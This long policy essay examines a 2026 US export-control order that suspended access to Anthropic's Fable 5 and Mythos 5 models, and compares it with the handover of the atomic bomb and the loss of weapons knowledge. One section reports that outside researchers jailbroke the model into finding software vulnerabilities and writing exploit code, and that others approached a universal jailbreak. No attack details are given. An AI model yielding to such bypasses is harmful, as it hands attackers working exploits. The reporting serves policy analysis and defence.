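For years, deemed exports mainly concerned businesses such as defence contractors and chipmakers. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced AI models on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. As a result, foreign employees at AI developers could normally work on a new model without a licence.

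On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defending computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

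The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned businesses that their own foreign employees might have indirect access through other software that sent prompts to the models.

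Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through outside cloud companies waited a little longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

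The settlement covered only those two models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review in the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026). Any developer with foreign staff has to take that seriously, because a similar letter would affect its employees as well as its customers.

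### What prompted the order

The known trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic called the bypass a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Neither of the company's two main public accounts of the episode addresses the alleged refusal.

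Anthropic later tested the claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If those results are right, the Amazon report was a weak reason to single out Fable 5, since a spy could have gotten the same help from other models. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only what was in the Amazon report.

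Officials may have had other evidence. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote on 9 June that his team had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within hours. After two more days of testing, the bypass sometimes worked for several steps of a harmful task. He claimed "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his remarks but could not establish whether they had influenced the order. Anthropic was correct that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the British result is more worrying than the Amazon report because the technique was broader.

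Kessler said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. That could be true even if Amazon's warning prompted the assessment. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing group. According to Anthropic, researchers there later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Without a published assessment from June, it is hard to tell whether officials found a danger specific to this model or reacted to a general weakness of all models.

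### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

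He cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. The regulation is a poor fit for a ban that applied equally to a British cancer researcher. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's consultation and public notice requirements. Kessler later said that other departments had conducted no review and that the law required none.

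The harder question is whether using a model counts as an export at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that it probably does not. Users receive answers but never see the weights or source code, and the Commerce Department's own rules say that potential access to a technology does not release it. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay responds that people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving someone the program as a deemed export. A company challenged the order in court on similar grounds on 23 June.

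In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order more plausible, at least in part. Some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. He thought the weights were the clearest case of controlled technology, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them.

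The order's legal basis was therefore strongest against the people whose exclusion could do the most harm to safety. Rozenshtein warned that it might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, made the opposing case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the cautious response to a possible cyber weapon is to stop access first and settle the technical arguments later. That argument is reasonable for anonymous users but much weaker for the company's own safety staff, who already knew the model. Lutnick exempted those staff two weeks later, and could have done so on 12 June.

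### Whether safety work stopped

Some safety work on the models continued during the ban. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Employees who were citizens or permanent residents could legally keep using the models to build and test the classifier. The company says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

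Some people's work probably did stop. Albergotti reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, and the order barred them from both models for at least two weeks. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. That larger group very likely included at least one foreign national.

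Foreign staff could still have worked on older models, or written code for the classifier without running Fable 5. But they could not have tried new attacks on Fable 5, which is how engineers usually find out whether a fix works.

Anthropic has not published how many people lost access or which projects they had to leave, and its account of the models' return does not mention internal research. NDTV's *“What To Believe?” US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes employees who were still asking for the reason nearly a week later, after managers had given them several different explanations. That is good evidence of disruption, but it doesn't show whether anyone missed a fault because of it. The ban also lasted only two weeks. A permanent one would have forced the company to reassign the work, and some of the researchers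 might have left.

### How many of a safety team would remain

A large share of the people who understand frontier models come from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It also cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which 38 per cent of researchers publishing at top AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

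These figures do not show how many researchers a nationality rule would exclude. Many people born abroad have become US citizens, and some Americans study in other countries. No developer publishes the citizenship of its safety staff.

Suppose a developer has a safety team of 40, of whom 28 were born abroad. Eight of those 28 have become citizens, eight have green cards, and 12 are on temporary visas. The government then moves the model to a Top Secret network. Five of the team's 20 citizens already hold Top Secret clearances, and the other 15 need them. Two of the 15 decide not to apply, officials refuse one, and the other 12 get clearances after eight months.

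| Situation | Team members who can work on the model | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 40 | Nobody |
| Export order like that of 12 June | 28 | 12 people on temporary visas |
| Rule that only citizens may work on it | 20 | The eight green-card holders as well |
| First day on the classified network | 5 | 15 citizens without clearances |
| Eight months later | 17 | Two who did not apply and one whom officials refused |

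The waiting time causes the worst shortage, even though the citizenship rule causes the largest permanent loss. If eight more of the foreign-born members had been citizens, the team would still have started with five people, because those eight would have had to wait too. Interim clearances could shorten the shortage, and the government could sponsor applicants months before the transfer. Neither would help the 20 noncitizens. Giving the visa holders green cards would free them from the export rule but would not make them eligible for clearances.

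A count also gives every team member equal weight. If the only person who understands a particular test loses access because they are on a temporary visa, the 17 who remain may be able to run it but not recognise a strange result.

### Espionage and vetting by individual risk

Developers have good reason to fear spies on their staff. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Someone with similar access to model weights could steal an entire system.

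The threat of foreign spying has changed how AI companies run their offices. According to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses enclosed "tented spaces", while Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. It also warned that hostile states might pressure employees after they joined.

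Supporters of exclusion can argue that a company can't reliably detect when a foreign government is pressuring an employee. An engineer may be loyal until police in her home country visit her parents. A nationality rule doesn't depend on detecting the pressure, and it is quick and cheap to apply. Before the June executive order, administration officials discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models, but they dropped the idea after companies objected.

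But nationality is a crude measure of that risk. A citizen's parents may live in the same town as her foreign colleague's, and an applicant with a false identity could claim to be American. Ding's secret business ties and the files he copied were better warning signs than his passport, since most Chinese engineers at Google had no such ties and copied no files. Exclusion can also create the danger it is supposed to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that researchers who lose federal funding over security concerns still have their ideas and now have a reason to look for support elsewhere, perhaps from a hostile government. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, prefers protecting clearly defined sensitive fields to excluding people by nationality.

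Just Security proposes such a system for AI developers, based on the technology control plans that defence and chip companies already use. Each developer would vet employees according to how much damage their access could do. For most employees, it would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests for cyber or biological weapons would also answer questions about their foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would undergo something close to government clearance vetting, with continuous checks. The developer would also record employees' questions to its internal models and the answers, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

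This plan would probably have caught Ding's conduct sooner than a blanket rule, provided that somebody read the records. It would also have let most of the 12 visa holders in the invented team keep working. But a company's own checks are weaker than the government's because companies can't search intelligence files. California law also gives employees the right to see certain background reports that outside investigators prepare, and a report on possible spying is of little use if its subject can read it. The June memorandum, NSPM-11, tells agencies to help willing companies with vetting. Officials could then keep the sensitive evidence and send the developer only a recommendation.

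Vetting people by individual risk would still exclude some safety researchers. If a model's answers might include controlled weapons information, the developer may need a licence for each foreign employee and must keep that person off the work while the application is pending. For Chinese citizens, the default under the rules on military technology is refusal. Just Security expects developers to exclude them from some tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model, but let them use it otherwise. This is far milder than the June order, but those tests are safety work, and a developer would need other people who could do them equally well.

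## How the atomic bomb passed from its builders to civilian and military control

Clearances and nationality rules also decided who could keep working on the atomic bomb after the Second World War. The US Army had run the Manhattan Project, whose scientists and engineers built the bomb, since 1942. In January 1947 it handed the project to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Over the next 20 years the Commission gave the finished weapons to the armed forces, while its laboratories kept designing and repairing them. The government excluded some of the people who had made the bomb possible, including its British partners and the physicist who had led the weapons laboratory.

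Two official histories supply most of the evidence on the transfers. Hewlett and Duncan wrote *Atomic Shield* (1972) as the Commission's own historians, with full access to its files. *Hewlett and Duncan 1969*, a short guide to the book from President and the Bomb, calls it a "first draft" that Commission officials could change, although the two historians wrote that the Commission only made them remove classified information. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an originally top secret Pentagon study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), treats military custody as the natural outcome.

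### From the Army to a civilian commission

Congress first considered a bill that would have let serving officers sit on a part-time governing board and fill its top administrative posts, but it chose civilian control instead. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission, which would develop, manufacture and keep atomic weapons. A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces, and an officer had to head the Commission's weapons division. The Act also let the president order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, a clause that later decided the dispute over who should have custody of them.

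The transfer took effect on 1 January 1947. It covered the production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and offices and laboratories in other states. Hewlett and Duncan count more than 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 contractor employees. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) gave higher figures for December 1946, with more than 5,000 direct employees and more than 50,000 contractor employees. On either count, roughly nine in ten people worked for a company or university under government contract.

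Those contractors stayed, so most of the staff kept the same job and employer after the transfer. David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, called their experience and loyalty the greatest asset it had acquired, according to Y-12's *Lilienthal and Groves comments on CEW transfer to AEC*. Military officers also stayed for the time being, and Hewlett and Duncan thought the programme would have collapsed without them.

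The new leaders knew far less about the bomb than their staff. Lilienthal was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, and he told senators he had no scientific background worth mentioning. Only one commissioner, the physicist Robert Bacher, had worked on the bomb. In late January, Lilienthal admitted he had not met General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, since the day of the transfer. The Army proposed Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, to run the weapons division, but the commissioners wanted a clean break and asked for other names.

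The General Advisory Committee, a group of nine outside scientists and engineers, made up for much of this inexperience. All nine had worked in the wartime programme, and they chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, as their chairman. The Act gave the committee only an advisory role, but in early 1947 the commissioners were busy with a bitter Senate fight over their confirmation, and they followed most of its advice. The commission that now controlled the bomb therefore relied mainly on the judgement of some of the people who had built it.

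They found Los Alamos in poor condition. Hewlett and Duncan call it "but a shell of the wartime organization". Most of its well-known scientists had left in 1945, the temporary buildings were falling apart, and the housing was intolerable. Oppenheimer concluded that nobody had seriously explored new weapons since the war. Norris Bradbury, his successor as director, had sent the Commission a research plan in November 1946, when Bacher was the only person at its headquarters who understood weapons.

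These people left mostly because the war was over, not because of the transfer itself. The long argument in Congress over who would own the laboratory made it harder to keep the remaining staff or replace those who had gone. Groves had been reluctant to start large projects on wartime authority that was about to end. An institution can therefore lose its experts while it waits for a handover.

Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal and his colleagues reported their findings to him at the White House on 3 April 1947. The written report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal gave the figure aloud. It was about 13, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), though other estimates are as low as seven. None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams who had assembled bombs during the war had broken up, and the military teams meant to replace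 them had not finished training.

Secrecy had helped to hide the problem. Before the transfer, only Groves and a few of his staff had known the size of the stockpile. When the advisory committee asked for the figure in February, Lilienthal would give it only orally, and only to within 20 per cent. The president did not learn that the arsenal contained no usable bomb until three months after the Commission had taken ownership of all of it.

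### The argument over who should hold the bombs

The armed forces wanted the finished weapons from the start. In November 1947 the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee wrote to Lilienthal that the forces could not be ready at all times without "actual custody of the completed weapons". In May 1948 Nichols, by then head of the military's own atomic weapons organisation, argued further that the weapons had to be under a single command in an emergency, and that soldiers could rely on a bomb only if they had already handled, assembled and repaired it.

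Bradbury's technical answer for the Commission was that the bombs were complicated and needed regular inspection, testing and maintenance. The engineers who inspected them also learned how to improve them, and he did not believe that soldiers could learn to do that. His argument and Nichols's led to a deadlock, since the Commission would not release the weapons to soldiers without experience, and soldiers could not gain it without the weapons.

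Donald Carpenter, an arms company executive who had taken over the liaison committee, proposed a compromise in which the armed forces would do all the custody work except the inspections that served development, and the Commission would have access to the weapons for those. Lilienthal refused on 18 June. He believed that civilian control of atomic energy depended on civilian custody of the bombs, so a better division of the maintenance work did not address his objection.

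Six days later the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. On 21 July James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, formally asked Truman for custody of the weapons. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. He had been blunter in private, where, according to Forrestal's diary, he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb.

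After the refusal, the two sides concentrated on rehearsing an emergency transfer, and the military gradually took over more of the daily work under Commission supervision. By 1950 the military had about 1,500 trained people. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the Commission had 11 employees and the armed forces had about 500, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs. Bradbury had underestimated what soldiers could learn. But they learned by working alongside the Commission's experts for several years before taking custody, which an immediate transfer in 1947 would not have allowed.

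The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 ended the deadlock. Bombs of that period had removable nuclear cores, so Truman could send the other parts abroad and leave the cores with the Commission. The table shows how custody then moved in stages.

| Date | What the armed forces received | What the Commission kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Bombs without cores, in Britain, on Guam and on an aircraft carrier | The nuclear cores |
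| 1951 | A small number of complete weapons, sent to Guam | All other cores |
| 1953 | Cores to match the bombs already on ships and at overseas bases under full US control | Most of the stockpile in the United States |
| 1955 | More weapons at bases at home and abroad | Weapons above 600 kilotons, even at military bases |
| 1959 | Every weapon at a base or on a ship, whatever its size | A reserve at storage sites |
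| 1967 | All finished weapons | Design, quality checks and major refits |

The Commission had little say in the most important of these steps. In April 1951 Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked the president for complete weapons. He called the White House and learned that Truman had already decided to agree. By then, at least one commissioner had concluded that civilian custody was "an empty concept".

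Under the 1955 arrangement, the Commission sent small detachments of civilian custodians to military bases, where they kept the cores of the largest bombs in locked structures. Nobody could insert a core unless a custodian approved and was present. But the custodians depended on the armed forces for their facilities and for most of their communications with the Commission. In an emergency, the base commander's men could also load a bomb onto an aircraft, though without its core.

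Military leaders complained that the system slowed them down, and a practice alert in June 1955 had already revealed serious delays in transferring weapons. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1956 that the dual arrangement served no real purpose, and that the presence of even a well-disguised civilian aboard an ammunition ship might reveal its cargo to an enemy. The Commission, which was supposed to keep the bombs out of military hands, agreed to let military officers act as its custodians, first in transport and on ships and then, from February 1957, at every dispersed site.

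New technology ended what was left of the old system. Engineers sealed the core inside newer weapons, so civilians no longer had a separate part to keep. Missiles in silos and submarines had to be ready within minutes. The stockpile had also grown from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959, which alone made the original arrangement hard to sustain. President Johnson ordered the final transfer in February 1967, and the two agencies signed the agreement to carry it out in March.

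Truman feared that a reckless officer might use the bomb without presidential approval, and civilian custody was one way to prevent that. After presidents gave up civilian custody, they formally kept the right to decide on use but delegated part of it. In 1956 Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. Once the officers who might be ordered to use nuclear weapons also held complete ones, a president who wanted a physical barrier against unauthorised use needed to have one built into the bomb.

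### Safety work on weapons in military hands

The agreement of March 1967 left the Commission responsible for quality checks, major refits and replacing parts that wore out. Its laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which had designed the weapons, continued to take samples back from the stockpile, dismantle them and look for faults. This division of work was close to the one Carpenter had suggested in 1948, and it has outlasted the Commission. The laboratories now belong to the Department of Energy, and their directors give the government a yearly assessment of whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

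The laboratories' best-known success was the coded lock, or permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In late 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They saw allied aircraft carrying American bombs, guarded by very few Americans. Agnew and engineers at Sandia promoted an electromechanical lock as a remedy. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO's European forces.

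The laboratories designed the coded locks, but the government controlled the codes. The locks therefore strengthened the president's authority over distant units without letting engineers stop a lawful order. They worked only where the armed forces accepted them and used them properly. In 1968 officials were still arranging locks for weapons in the Pacific, and the Navy's submarine warheads never had them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept a similar code on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, but the Air Force denied it.

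The laboratories were much less successful at protecting weapons against accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Sandia then developed a better design, in which "strong links" block the electrical path to the detonators unless they receive a specific signal, and "weak links" fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong links can give way.

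In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president at Sandia, warned the Commission that older bombs might not stay safe in a crash or fire, and he wanted the government to refit or retire them. The first weapon with the full new safety design entered the stockpile in 1977, but the Air Force kept older ones on bombers ready to take off. In 1990 a panel of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, reported to Congress that only slightly more than half of the stockpile had the modern protection. That year the Pentagon removed one older type of missile from the alert bombers, after the laboratory directors had warned Congress of the danger.

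The engineers knew about the problem and had a solution for 16 years, but they could not order a refit. The armed services had to release the weapons for refitting, and refits competed with new weapons for money and factory time. Officials could also argue that the older bombs would soon be retired. No accident with an American weapon caused a nuclear explosion during those years, which suggests that the older designs were safer than the worst estimates or that the country was lucky. A builder's right to examine a system is of limited use if nobody has to act on the findings.

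### The scientists' advice on using the bomb

Before handing over the bomb, some of its builders had tried to influence its use. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that other countries would soon learn to make atomic bombs and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely. The committee, which included Leo Szilard, recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work in Chicago, forwarded the committee's report, known as the Franck Report, to Washington with a note saying that it had overlooked the lives a quick end to the war might save.

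The government's own scientific panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the four reported that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. They also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems that the bomb created. They thus gave up any special right to decide on its use. Amodei made the same concession to the Pentagon in 2026, but the panel made it while recommending that the military use the bomb.

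Szilard next organised a petition to Truman. The version of 17 July, with 70 signatures from the Chicago laboratory, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Szilard sent it through official channels. Groves received it around 25 July and kept it until 1 August, when he passed it to the office of the Secretary of War. Truman was in Germany and almost certainly never saw it. The order to use the atomic bomb had gone out on 25 July, and the first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

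Not all the builders agreed with the petitioners. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. Truman might well have rejected the petition even if he had read it. The more serious fault in the procedure was that the man in charge of delivering the bomb also controlled its critics' route to the president.

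### The British partners

British scientists had helped start the bomb project, and about two dozen people from a British mission worked at Los Alamos. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to share the work, and intended the partnership to continue after the war. The 1946 Act then cut the British off from nearly all information about weapons and the production of nuclear materials. Senator Brien McMahon, its sponsor, later said he had not known about the wartime agreements.

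A limited exchange resumed under an understanding reached in January 1948, but it soon broke down. Cyril Smith, a British-born metallurgist on the General Advisory Committee, was going to discuss the metallurgy of plutonium in Britain that year. The Commission had approved the subject as basic science, but told him not to discuss it after other officials realised that it was also essential to making a bomb. Knowledge that improves safety is often also useful for weapons, so a rule against sharing weapons knowledge is likely to restrict work on safety too.

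The best argument for excluding the British was the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in their mission who had given the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. He confessed in January 1950, and the case ended talks on closer cooperation. But Fuchs had passed on the main secrets by 1945, so the Act came too late to stop him. The Act also did not stop Britain from getting the bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team that tested a British bomb in October 1952.

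Excluding Britain may also have made its reactors less safe. Graphite in a reactor stores energy when neutrons strike it, and British engineers had to learn how to release that energy with little American help. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire during one of these releases and spread radioactive material over the countryside. American data might not have prevented the fire, since the large American reactors ran at different temperatures. Congress amended the Act in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and the United States and Britain signed an agreement that July to share weapons information again.

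### Oppenheimer's clearance

The commissioners first reviewed Oppenheimer's security file in March 1947. It showed that his brother had been a Communist and that his wife had a radical background. Two senior figures from the wartime programme, James Conant and Vannevar Bush, assured Lilienthal that Groves had known all this when he chose Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos. The Commission kept Oppenheimer, but suspended his clearance six years later under the chairmanship of Lewis Strauss, who had been one of the five commissioners in 1947.

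In October 1949 Oppenheimer's advisory committee had recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Truman overruled it in January 1950. Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but kept his clearance as a consultant. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and in December the Commission suspended his clearance. Nichols, now its general manager, signed the letter of charges.

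A board of three heard the case over almost four weeks in April and May 1954. It found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The majority objected to his associations, his "susceptibility to influence" and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June, the day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire, the commissioners agreed by four votes to one. Most of the four left the hydrogen bomb out of their reasons and relied on defects of character, especially the false story he had told security officers in 1943 about a friend's suggestion of passing information to the Soviet Union. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented.

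Oppenheimer's hearing was unfair in several ways. The board spent a week reading FBI files with the Commission's lawyer before the defence could speak. In cross-examination, that lawyer could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's own lawyer, who had no clearance, could not see. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. Nichols then gave the commissioners a recommendation that rearranged the charges, and the defence had no chance to answer it.

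In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance because the Commission had broken its own rules. She did not reconsider whether he had been a security risk. Oppenheimer had died in 1967, so the government could not regain his advice.

Oppenheimer's lie to the security officers was serious enough that an official could reasonably have refused him a clearance in 1943. But Groves knew about the lie that year and kept him because the Army needed him. By 1954 the government had other weapons scientists and disliked his advice. Losing one part-time consultant probably did little direct harm to the weapons programme. The greater risk was that other scientists would become less candid, since the hearing had shown that a scientist's opinion on a weapon could become part of the case against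 his clearance.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The government had paid for the Manhattan Project and owned its plants, materials and weapons. The 1947 transfer therefore moved public property from one agency to another, with no shareholders to compensate and no company that could sue. When the Commission and the armed forces later disagreed about custody, the president could settle it because both sides worked for him. Anthropic, by contrast, could take the Pentagon to court, continue to sell to other customers and refuse to make another version. The bomb's history is a poor guide to how a government would acquire a private AI system, but it is more useful for understanding how two organisations can divide the work once the government has one.

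In July 1945 an Army general signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test device, and the scientists no longer had it. A receipt for model weights would mean much less, since the developer normally keeps the original. This helps safety in one way, because the developer can look for faults in its own copy, whereas the weapons laboratories had to get samples back from the armed forces. But nobody can count copies of a model as reliably as bomb cores in a vault.

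A bomb's coded lock is also harder to reproduce for an AI model because the model can be copied. The lock inside a bomb stays with the bomb, but someone who obtains a model's weights in usable form can run them on a machine without the lock. Rules about who holds the key are easier to apply to AI. NSPM-11 addresses companies and adversaries that could disable a system, so a control that the developer designs and senior officials operate would seem to comply with it.

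The two technologies also change at different speeds. The armed forces took 20 years to get custody of all the weapons, and a bomb could stay in service for decades. A frontier model may be out of date within a year. Faster replacement could avoid the kind of long wait for refits that followed Fowler's warning, provided the government accepts the new version. But it also leaves less time for the kind of apprenticeship that soldiers had at the storage sites, and some of what officials learn about one model's faults will not apply to the next.

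The weapons laboratories never operated the arsenal in the field, so the custody dispute most resembles the case of an installed copy such as Claude Gov. The comparison does not fit a company that runs its model as a service. If the government later moves that model to its own machines and keeps a few company engineers on site, those engineers will be more like the Commission's custodians in 1955, who had formal authority over the bombs but relied on the base for communications.

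## How safety knowledge is lost when the builders leave

The American weapons laboratories kept the job of checking and repairing nuclear weapons after the armed forces took custody of them, but they could not keep everyone who had made the weapons. By 2000 the government had lost most of its knowledge of how to make a material used in one of its main submarine warheads. The experts had retired or moved to other work, though no rule had excluded them, and hardly anyone had written down what they did.

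### Written knowledge and tacit knowledge

When engineers leave, their explicit knowledge stays behind in drawings, specifications, code and test results, which anyone with access can copy. They take with them their tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully record. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would let a stranger ride one.

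Teams also lose a lot of knowledge that they could have written down but didn't. A drawing shows the design that worked, but it seldom shows the designs that failed or explains why a part is thicker than it seems to need to be. The engineers remember these things, so they see no need to write them down. A successor who wants to save weight may then make the part thinner without knowing why it was thick.

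Ordinary staff turnover erodes this unwritten knowledge quickly. Suppose 100 people build a system, and each year a fifth of the remaining original members leave. After one year 80 of them are left, and after five years about 33. If the organisation replaces everyone who leaves, its headcount stays at 100, so the loss doesn't show in its staff numbers.

The calculation overstates the damage if newcomers work beside experienced staff long enough to learn from them, and understates it if people leave together, as they would if a contract ended or a clearance rule took effect. If only one engineer understands a fault, there is a one-in-three chance that the engineer will still be there after five years.

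The loss can stay hidden because running a system takes much less knowledge than changing it. Operators can use a reliable machine for decades without asking why its designers built it that way. The question comes up when a part wears out, a supplier closes, or someone wants to use the machine for a new purpose, and by then the people who knew the answer may have left. At Los Alamos, most of the well-known scientists left more than a year before the president learned that no bomb was ready to use.

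### What the bomb designers could not write down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, asked whether the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons. They combined the history of the early bomb programmes with interviews. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, that they spoke to nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The researchers had no security clearances and kept to unclassified matters, so they asked about how designers worked rather than how particular weapons worked.

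By the 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate a nuclear explosion, but this written knowledge was not enough. The designers said that the programs captured 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Past tests and older colleagues had given experienced designers a feel for which parts of a program to trust in a given case. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One man tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

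Some of this judgement concerned small manufacturing flaws. When a factory found a nick or a scratch on a component, it sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether the flaw mattered. In the late 1980s the designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. A manual could hardly have listed every possible scratch. If the designers had left, the factory could still have found flaws, but it would have had to discard many usable parts or guess which flaws were harmless.

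The history of copying the atomic bomb supports the interviews. Soviet scientists set out to reproduce the American bomb from a detailed description supplied by Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, requested 70 people. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The British took five years, even though some of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Each of those scientists knew only part of the work, and they could know what a component should look like without knowing how to make it.

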